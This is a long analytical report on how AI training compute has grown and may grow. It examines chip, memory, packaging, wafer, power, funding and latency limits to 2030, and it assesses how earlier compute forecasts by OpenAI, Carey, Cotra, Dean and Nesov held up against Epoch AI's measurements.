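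If chips had not improved, compute would have grown 3.1-fold a year, or 3.5-fold using the 1.41-fold yearly chip improvement that Epoch AI measured in training runs. After five years, the largest run would have been about a tenth to a sixth of its actual size. To match Colossus with 2017 technology, xAI would have needed about 1.6 million V100s.

These calculations assume that slower chips would not have changed what developers bought. A developer with datacentre space for a fixed number of chips might have trained for longer, while one with a fixed budget could have bought more of the older, cheaper chips. If budgets had grown as they did but performance per dollar had not improved, training compute would have grown about 3.8-fold a year (5/1.32). Budgets might have grown more slowly, though, because the same money would have bought less capable models.

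## What could hold back AI compute before 2030?

Memory is the main limit on the supply of AI chips in late 2026, and packaging and the newest wafers are scarce too. Electricity may become the main limit towards 2030, and investors could stop paying for the expansion at any time. Better chips save wafers and electricity but do much less to relieve the memory shortage.

### The 2024 estimate

In 2024 training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and the largest runs had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published that year, estimates the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030, assuming a run lasts two to nine months.

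| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the first limit and chip production as the second. Six more years of fourfold annual growth would reach the same figure (5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹). Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so a run of that size would need 400 times as much compute, which would take a little over four years to reach at the same growth rate.

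The estimate for data has the widest range, and better chips don't affect it directly. The largest known training set had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI put the indexed web at 500 trillion, about 30 times as much. Developers usually enlarge the model and its training data together, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images, video and AI-generated text could raise this limit, though generating the text might double the compute a run needs.

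Epoch AI assumed that a single training run could use 26% of the world's AI chips, which now looks too high. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only 20–30% of those chips at the end of 2025, so even if an average company among them had used all its chips for one run, it would have had only about a third of the assumed share. However, Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic added computing power faster than the industry as a whole in 2025, so the three companies' share may rise.

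### Why wafers were not the bottleneck in 2025

An AI chip needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging that joins the two. Nearly all leading AI chips use TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, which mounts the dies and memory on a thin, finely wired slice of silicon called an interposer.

In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had used in 2025.

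| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

No company publishes these shares. To estimate the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by a likely wafer price and added about 10% for other manufacturers. It took the size of the HBM market from Micron, one of the three main suppliers, and packaging capacity from analysts' reports. For demand, it multiplied the number of chips each company sold by the components in each chip, including those lost to defects. It also counted unsold stock at Nvidia and AMD and allowed for the 8 to 16 weeks between using a component and shipping the chip.

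The B200 shows why AI chips took so few logic wafers. Each wafer yields 36 working dies and each chip uses two, so a million B200s use about 56,000 wafers, less than 2% of the year's supply.

AI companies already buy 90% of HBM, so they can't get much more by outbidding other customers, whereas they can with logic wafers. This share doesn't by itself prove a shortage, because hardly anyone else buys HBM and AI companies would take most of it even if it were plentiful. Suppliers had sold out, which is more direct evidence of a shortage.

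Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) revises the packaging share to 80–85% and identifies packaging as the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the limit as companies switched to chips that carry more of it, such as Nvidia's B300.

### Packaging

In 2024, Epoch AI expected TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to grow 30–100% a year, and it has grown at almost the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a capacity of 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Growth from about 14,500 to 106,000 in three years is 94% a year.

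Other reports give different figures. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper that puts capacity above 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and forecasts 260,000 by 2028.

Even these expansions may fall slightly short. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a forecast by the research firm DIGITIMES that TSMC's customers will need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or 180,000 a month. If capacity rises steadily through 2027 from 106,000 to 227,000 wafers a month, or from 130,000 to 200,000, it will average about 165,000 a month, 8% less than customers need.

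Denser logic would let each package do more arithmetic, but new chips take longer to test. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive.

Customers are looking for alternatives, such as Intel's EMIB packaging, which embeds small silicon bridges under the edges of the dies instead of using a full interposer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use it for some Trainium3 chips in 2027 and Google to use it for a TPU in 2028.

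### Memory

Micron estimates that HBM sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. That is faster than the 45–60% annual growth in the forecasts Epoch AI relied on in 2024, though higher prices may account for some of the increase.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. In Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), a Samsung executive expects HBM to grow from 20% of DRAM production to nearly 30% in 2027. If total production stayed the same, HBM output would rise by nearly 50% in a year, while the computing capacity of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. To sustain that growth, the industry would need new memory factories or chips that do more arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM.

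Newer memory will worsen the shortage in one respect. According to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), Samsung says the dies of HBM4E and HBM5 will be larger and have more metal layers, so each will take up more factory capacity. Processors that can do more arithmetic with the same amount of memory would let the memory supply support more training, but would help much less with generating text.

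Suppliers disagree about how long the shortage will last:

- Samsung has sold all its HBM4 for 2027. It expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue in 2028.
- Micron expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, as Engadget reports.
- SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, expects a shortage until 2030, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. In July its chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year, as Roach (2026), in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, reported.

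These companies profit from the shortage and, according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026), want to reassure investors about future sales. Contracts are firmer evidence, and CNews reports that Samsung has committed 60–70% of its capacity to long-term customers. Reports on SK Hynix conflict. CNews describes its output as practically sold out until 2029, but Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) mentions contracts for just over half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028.

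New supply arrives slowly. Root.cz reports that one $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030. Manufacturers also have reason to be cautious, because demand may have fallen by the time a plant opens. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks.

### Wafers and EUV machines

AI companies could easily get logic wafers in 2025, but no longer can. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, September 2026) reported that TSMC was short of both 3 nm and 2 nm capacity. Nvidia's Rubin chips add to the demand for 3 nm wafers and had begun shipping by late October, according to Epoch AI.

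The supply of the most advanced wafers has grown faster than the 5–20% a year that Epoch AI projected in 2024. Its later quarterly estimates for 3 nm and 5 nm add up to 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, the increase was 30%. Both growth rates may be somewhat high because Epoch AI assumes constant wafer prices, so a price rise would look like extra wafers.

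TSMC plans to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC also expects to open one 3 nm factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and another a year later.

New factories need EUV machines, which only ASML makes. It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It now expects demand to exceed supply in both years and is looking for ways to expand further in 2028 (IBTimes, 2026, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*).

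AI companies can still take wafers from makers of phones and laptops. The growth of AI computing from this source is

growth = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share × growth in computing per wafer.

If the supply of wafers grows 30% a year and AI's share of it rises from 12% in 2025 to 50% in 2030, or 33% a year, AI chips get 1.3 × 1.33 = 1.73 times as many wafers each year. If density also doubles every six years, each wafer holds 12% more transistors a year, so the number of transistors made for AI chips grows 1.94-fold a year. To keep computing capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, designers would have to get another 29% a year from shorter number formats or better use of each transistor.

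### Electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, starting from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but overhead brings the peak to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts for the cluster. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, 8-bit numbers to halve the power needed and longer training to cut it to a third. Together these reduce the power 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

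The table applies the same overhead to the 1,100-watt B300 and adds a hypothetical chip with twice its efficiency. Each run lasts nine months at 40% utilisation and uses 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Watts with overhead | Chips in 1 gigawatt | Largest run with 1 gigawatt | Power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,700 | 590,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 18 gigawatts |
| B300 | 2,670 | 370,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 13 gigawatts |
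| Twice as efficient as the B300 | 2,670 | 370,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 6.4 gigawatts |

Another doubling of efficiency would cut the power needed for such a run by over 6 gigawatts. At the recent pace, a doubling takes two and a half to three years. The assumed overhead is reasonable, since Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,570 watts each.

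Electricity supply has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected. It projected that the capacity of AI datacentres in the United States would grow from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, or about 47% a year before the starting figure was rounded. But AI datacentres worldwide had tens of gigawatts of capacity by late 2025. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes in a later analysis, US capacity at least tripled in two years.

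The estimate of 5 gigawatts for the largest campus may also be too low. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, and at that rate it would grow from 1.1 to 5 gigawatts in 22 months.

It is less clear whether the grid can keep up. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but Epoch AI found that connecting a new plant to the US grid took about five years on average, and building a transmission line took about ten. It estimated that power would add 40% to the cost of the GPUs by 2030, so delays are a more serious problem than price. In a later study with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4–16 gigawatts.

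Companies can spread a training run over several sites to draw power from more than one part of the grid, but the sites need fast links between them. Epoch AI calculated that sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion weights through a single modern network switch would take 4.9 seconds per batch and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using many switches in parallel would remove this limit at a modest cost compared with the chips.

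### Money

The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $1 trillion at that price. If computing per dollar improves 32% a year for four years, the cost falls to about $330 billion. Buildings and power equipment probably won't get cheaper that quickly, but a company could use the same hardware for many runs.

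Few companies can pay such sums from their own income. The 2024 annual reports of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft show a combined operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, of about $451 billion. The companies spent about $217 billion of it, or 48%, on buildings and equipment. If that spending grew 70% a year and cash flow grew 20%, spending would exceed cash flow in a little over two years. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

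AI spending has been growing even faster than in this example. According to Epoch AI, the cost of components for AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Continued growth therefore depends on investors' confidence. Asianet Newsable reports that AI-linked shares fell in October 2026 on renewed doubts about the returns on AI investment.

### The latency limit

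Latency is the delay before a result arrives, however much arithmetic the chips can do at once. A developer normally updates a model after each batch of tokens and can't start the next batch until that update is complete. Within a batch, the calculation has to go through the model's layers one after another, first forwards and then backwards. The minimum duration of a run is therefore

T = (D/B) × L × t,

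where D is the number of training tokens, B the number per batch, L the number of layers and t the minimum time per layer.

Epoch AI used a delay of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100 and 9.2 microseconds for eight linked GPUs to combine their results. A batch passes through each layer twice, with four multiplications in sequence each time, so t is at least 8 × (4.5 + 9.2) ≈ 110 microseconds.

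A model with 700 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight in batches of 60 million tokens, would need about 233 million batches. To finish in nine months, each batch could take only 0.1 seconds, which is enough for about 830 layers at 120 microseconds each. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. But a cluster large enough for this has to exchange results between many servers. Epoch AI estimated that this raises the time per layer to about 400 microseconds and cuts the largest possible run to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

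Doubling a chip's FLOP/s doesn't change any term in the formula. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of weights, the largest possible run is proportional to (B/t)^1.5. Halving the delay or doubling the batch therefore allows a run 2.8 times as large. Batches can't grow indefinitely, because beyond a certain size additional tokens improve the update very little. For its range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, Epoch AI assumes that this size increases as models grow.

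Epoch AI suggested linking more GPUs directly, among other remedies, and Nvidia has since increased the number it links from eight to 72. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP around the end of 2030.

### Which constraint comes first?

The table ranks the constraints by how soon they are likely to slow growth. Money comes last because its timing is unpredictable. The last column gives the effect of higher transistor density in logic, the part of chip progress closest to Moore's Law.

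| Constraint | When it slows growth | Effect of denser logic |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Now, until 2027–2030 | Almost none |
| Packaging | Now, perhaps until 2028 | More arithmetic per package |
| Advanced wafers and EUV | Now, until at least 2028 | More transistors per wafer |
| Electricity | Some sites now, the largest runs towards 2030 | Some, if smaller transistors also use less energy |
| Latency | About 2030 or later | Almost none |
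| Money | Whenever investors lose confidence | Little, since transistors have hardly become cheaper |

Analysts disagree most about the middle of this ranking. According to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), chipmakers now compete in packaging rather than logic. Epoch AI expects memory to stay the bottleneck through 2027 and advanced wafers to become a more serious one over the next few years. Epoch AI's view fits recent evidence better, because TSMC plans to roughly double its packaging capacity in 2027, while ASML can't fully meet demand for its machines before 2029.

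Forecasts about electricity also differ. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, and considered power the most likely obstacle, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In *AI in 2030*, published later that year, Epoch still considered it feasible for computing to keep growing on trend until 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown.

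## How well do hardware trends predict AI training compute?

Hardware trends predict training compute poorly while spending is growing fast, but much better when spending levels off. The main forecasts since 2018 mostly assumed rates of hardware improvement close to those later measured. Their largest errors were in predicting how quickly developers' spending would grow and how much algorithms would improve.

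### Spending times computing per dollar

Most forecasts multiply two quantities:

C(t) = S(t) × P(t).

C is the compute of the largest training run in year t, S the money spent on it, and P the number of operations a dollar buys. For a chip with speed F, utilisation U, L seconds of service and a price K that includes its share of servers, networks and buildings,

P = F·U·L/K.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, puts the cost of a Blackwell chip that does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16 at about $55,000. Over four years at 40% utilisation, each dollar buys 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting electricity. A billion dollars therefore buys 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, between four and five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

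Both factors have a growth rate and a ceiling. Investors will pay only so much for one run, and physics limits how efficient chips can become. If spending multiplies by s each year, it reaches its ceiling after

T = ln(S_max/S₀)/ln s

years. Until then, compute grows by s times the improvement in computing per dollar. Afterwards only the improvement in computing per dollar remains.

Some forecasters measure spending on a training run as the purchase price of the whole system. Others count only part of that price, in proportion to the share of the system's working life that the run takes up. A run of three and a half months uses about 7% of a four-year life, so on a $25 billion system it costs $25 billion by the first measure and $1.8 billion by the second.

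### OpenAI's trend and its critics

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", extrapolated training compute directly, without separating hardware improvements from spending. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's Law.

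OpenAI attributed the faster growth partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years, because the largest runs used hardware worth only millions of dollars while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years without any hardware breakthrough.

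Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. Suppose compute grows tenfold every a years and its price falls tenfold every h years. The trend can then last

T = log₁₀(S_max/S₀)/(1/a − 1/h)

years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million and the private ceiling at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year. OpenAI's trend gives a = 0.97. For h he used 4 to 12 years, because hardware prices had fallen much more slowly in recent years than over the previous quarter-century. The formula gives 3.5 to 4.2 years. Carey's own results run from 3.7 to 4.6 years because he subtracted 1/h from a instead of from 1/a, a slip that hardly affects his conclusion.

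The assumed rate of hardware progress also has little effect on when the trend ends. Tripling it postpones the end by only nine months, because spending has to supply nearly all of a tenfold yearly increase in compute. Even a government willing to spend $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, could have continued the trend for only about another year.

*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the trend broke immediately, with less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. By 2021, a training run on the trend line would have needed 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and cost $0.2–1.5 billion. The finding depended on disputed estimates. An earlier calculation put the training compute of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have roughly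 fit the trend. The 2021 post calculated 2 × 10²³, and a commenter lowered that to 6 × 10²², a fortieth of the first figure.

Training compute has not kept up with OpenAI's trend. Extending that trend from AlphaGo Zero, at 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017, to Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 2.8 × 10³¹ FLOP, but Grok 4 used roughly 55,000 times less. Compute grew about 2.8-fold a year between the two systems, compared with 11.5-fold under OpenAI's trend. Lohn and Musser (2022) still used the trend's 3.4-month doubling time in *AI and Compute* to project training costs.

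Carey described his dates as upper bounds, so the early break doesn't refute him. His ceiling on what a private company could spend on an experiment has held up less well than his reasoning. Nesov estimates that the system OpenAI planned for 2026 at Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion to build, which is above that ceiling. But the ceiling applied to the computing used in one experiment, which costs much less than building the system.

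*Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (Garfinkel, 2019) argued that if compute had grown faster than people thought, as OpenAI's trend suggested, then each unit had contributed less to progress than they thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow soon. He noted that observers of other fields treat fast-rising research inputs as a bad sign, citing Bloom and colleagues (2018), whose examples include semiconductor manufacturing. He was right that growth at that rate couldn't last, but after 2020 compute grew about fivefold a year, and AI kept improving with it.

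### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI with transformative effects, if the compute required were similar to quantities from biology, such as the computation in a human brain. The report projected hardware prices and spending separately. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold, which takes 20 halvings, or 50 years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The median estimate was the early 2050s.

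*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews these inputs using a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Cotra's numbers and Tom Davidson's 2023 update against Epoch AI's later data. Both forecasts were close on spending and on computing per dollar. A rough calculation supports this for spending. Training Grok 4 would have taken about 350 million GPU-hours in FP16 at 40% utilisation. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that costs $700 million, not far from Cotra's $1 billion.

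The forecasts underestimated algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They assumed it made each operation 1.3 times as useful every year, while Epoch AI estimates 3 times. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

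Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency. The first column below combines the forecasts of Cotra and Davidson, and its compute figure is their 3.6-fold total divided by 1.3.

| | Forecast, per year | Epoch AI's data, per year | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | about 4-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 65-fold |
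| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | about 230-fold |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts also did not allow for training runs getting longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year, which alone is enough to explain the gap in training compute.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date depends on spending growing and algorithms improving at their recent pace.

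The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model merely restated an assumption that Moore's Law would continue. Alexander replies that the law hardly mattered, because AI is on course to reach the required compute before hardware progress stops. That reply is fair for forecasts of the 2030s, but the objection was stronger against the original date in the 2050s, since spending would have reached its ceiling by then and only hardware and algorithms could still improve. Marius Hobbhahn made the more practical criticism that Cotra used single values for the price halving time and for algorithmic progress. Probability distributions would have shown how much the result depended on those two inputs.

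### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, started from the supply of chips instead of money. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research during 2027. Dean multiplied three growth rates:

1.35 (computing per mm² of silicon) × 1.65 (silicon area made into AI chips) × 1.5 (the leading company's share) ≈ 3.4-fold a year.

Without the last factor, the world's computing stock grows about 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027.

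Two Epoch AI publications allow an early check. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates OpenAI's capacity. The table is in millions of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's world figure for 2024 is a third of the 20 million that companies had bought by the end of 2025, and Dean's OpenAI figure for 2025 is his 2024 estimate multiplied by his growth factor of 3.4.

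| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 1.6 | 1.7 |

Dean's projection for 2025 is close to the actual level, partly because two errors cancelled. Dean started too high but then assumed growth of only 2.1-fold a year, while Epoch AI found threefold. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, the stock has to grow 2.2-fold a year from its actual 2025 level, and in mid-2026 it was still growing 2.6-fold a year.

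OpenAI's capacity would have to grow 3- to 3.4-fold a year to reach the 15–20 million H100-equivalents that Dean projects for the leading company. It grew more than fourfold in 2025, although Epoch AI has elsewhere estimated the company's growth at only 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI internally expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of datacentre capacity in 2027, which is consistent with Dean's forecast of about 10.

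Dean underestimated production growth more than hardware improvement. He first expected packaging and memory output to double each year, then lowered his estimate to 65% annual growth because newer chips are harder to make. TSMC's packaging capacity has grown by about 94% a year since 2023, so his original estimate would have been closer.

Dean's hardware assumption, by contrast, looks generous. He attributed a 1.7-fold gain in Nvidia's Rubin chip to the move from TSMC's 5 nm family to 3 nm. TSMC claims a 1.6-fold increase in density for logic alone, and WikiChip Fuse's example chip, which includes SRAM, became only about 1.3 times as dense. Faster clocks could make up some of the difference. Dean also thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely before 2028, but TSMC was already short of 3 nm and 2 nm capacity in September 2026.

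Europe 2031's later *Compute Forecast*, which covers the years to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's model, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

### A slowdown after 2028

Nesov's argument is about what happens when spending reaches its ceiling. He compares the systems used to train leading models in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Their prices cover the complete systems, including buildings.

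| Year | System | FLOP/s in FP16 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |

Computing power grew about 3.55-fold a year over the four years. Between 2024 and 2026, the price of a system grew 2.35-fold a year and computing power per dollar grew 1.42-fold a year. If the price kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 price barely plausible and the 2030 price out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

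If spending then stops growing, only the gain in computing per dollar is left, about 1.4-fold a year. Computing power would have risen 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Repeating that would take

ln 2,000/ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050.

A commenter whose figures match Dean's model replied that the slowdown would be milder. Chip production might keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. Lower margins could pay for part of this, since Nvidia would probably have to cut its prices when demand stopped growing. Nesov answered that eliminating avoidable margins could save at most about 60% of a system's cost. This one-time saving would bring the second 2,000-fold rise forward by less than three years.

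The argument for a slowdown is sound if spending stalls, because no plausible rate of hardware progress can replace spending that more than doubles every year. The date of the slowdown is much less certain, because Nesov's ceiling is a judgement about what investors will tolerate. Carey's figure of $20 billion came from the same kind of judgement. Nesov's forecast for 2026 has held up so far. The system it describes amounts to 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI put the largest site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November.

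### A hardware forecast graded by its author

The 2021 essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, published under the name Veedrac, was optimistic about hardware. It argued that transistors were still improving faster than most people believed, and that the physical limits people quoted ignored most of the remaining room for improvement. If transistors stopped shrinking, it argued, cheaper manufacturing or more spending could continue the growth. It also argued that no physical limit meaningfully restricted the size of AI systems.

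In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac graded these claims. Links between chips met or exceeded the essay's expectations. The claim that AI performance would follow transistor density could not be tested, because specialised circuits had improved performance much more than density did. Veedrac had also counted on new kinds of memory, but little more was heard of most of them after Intel and Micron's 3D XPoint failed. Veedrac concludes that having ten candidate technologies helped less than expected, because each was so unlikely to succeed, and that the most ordinary solution is usually the most likely. Ordinary improvements made DRAM slightly better than the essay had assumed.

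The full verdict on the essay's claim that funding could grow and buy far more compute is "Yeah." The essay was therefore right about AI compute because of funding, which had little to do with its evidence on transistors.

In a forecast that is still open, jacob_cannell commented on the essay that standard AI chips had a 65% chance of doing ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. Veedrac, who was more pessimistic, has since used an AI tool to estimate a gain of about 2.9-fold at a fixed number format. This agrees with Nvidia's datasheets, which list the B200 as about three times as efficient as the A100. If the 2.9-fold gain took four years, the same pace would give about 6.4-fold after seven. Including the switch to 4-bit numbers would push the gain well past tenfold, so the outcome depends on whether that switch counts, which the forecast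 did not specify.

### Scenarios to 2040

How much the hardware rate matters depends on how spending changes. The table starts in 2030 and compares annual improvements of 40% and 10% in computing per dollar. The last two columns give the time until training compute reaches 1,000 times its 2030 level.

| Growth in spending per year | Compute in 2040, hardware +40% | Compute in 2040, hardware +10% | Years to 1,000-fold, +40% | Years to 1,000-fold, +10% |
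|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29-fold | 2.6-fold | 21 | 72 |
| 10% | 75-fold | 6.7-fold | 16 | 36 |
| 100% | 30,000-fold | 2,700-fold | 6.7 | 8.8 |

In every row, the faster hardware rate gives 11 times as much compute in 2040 as the slower one. The slower rate delays a 1,000-fold increase in compute by half a century if spending stays flat, but by only two years if spending doubles every year.

The spending growth in the bottom row can't last a decade, because doubling every year from $140 billion would take spending past $140 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. The top two rows are therefore more realistic for most of the 2030s. If the largest training run in 2030 used 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that Epoch AI's 2024 study found feasible, and spending then stayed flat, the largest run in 2040 would use 5.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the faster hardware improvement and 5.2 × 10²⁹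 with the slower.

The date spending stops growing matters about as much. At Nesov's growth rate of 2.35-fold a year, two more years multiply spending by 5.5. Hardware takes five years to improve by the same factor at 40% a year, and 18 years at 10%.

These scenarios treat hardware progress and spending as independent, but they probably are not. Chipmakers fund research from sales, and each new process has cost more to develop and build than the last. If purchases of AI chips stopped growing, research budgets might stop growing too, and hardware would then improve more slowly just when forecasts depended on it most. However, competition for a flat market would also squeeze chipmakers' margins, which could lower prices. A one-off price cut of 60% would multiply computing per dollar by 2.5, nearly as much as ten years of improvement at 10% a year.

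### Extrapolating a trend or listing its sources

Forecasters disagree about how to choose the rate of hardware improvement. Some extend the measured trend because it has continued despite many predictions that it would end. Others examine where each past gain came from and whether it can happen again. The table shows that extrapolation has worked reasonably well so far.

| Forecast | Assumed hardware improvement per year | Measure |
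|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 21–78% | Computing per dollar |
| Cotra, 2020 | 32% | Computing per dollar |
| Dean, 2025 | 35% | Computing per mm² |
| Nesov, 2025 | 40% | Computing per dollar of complete system |

Epoch AI measured growth of 32% a year for GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and 49% a year for AI chips sold in 2023–2025. The later figure is closer to 30% for developers who keep using 16-bit numbers. Apart from the ends of Carey's wide range, all these assumptions were roughly right.

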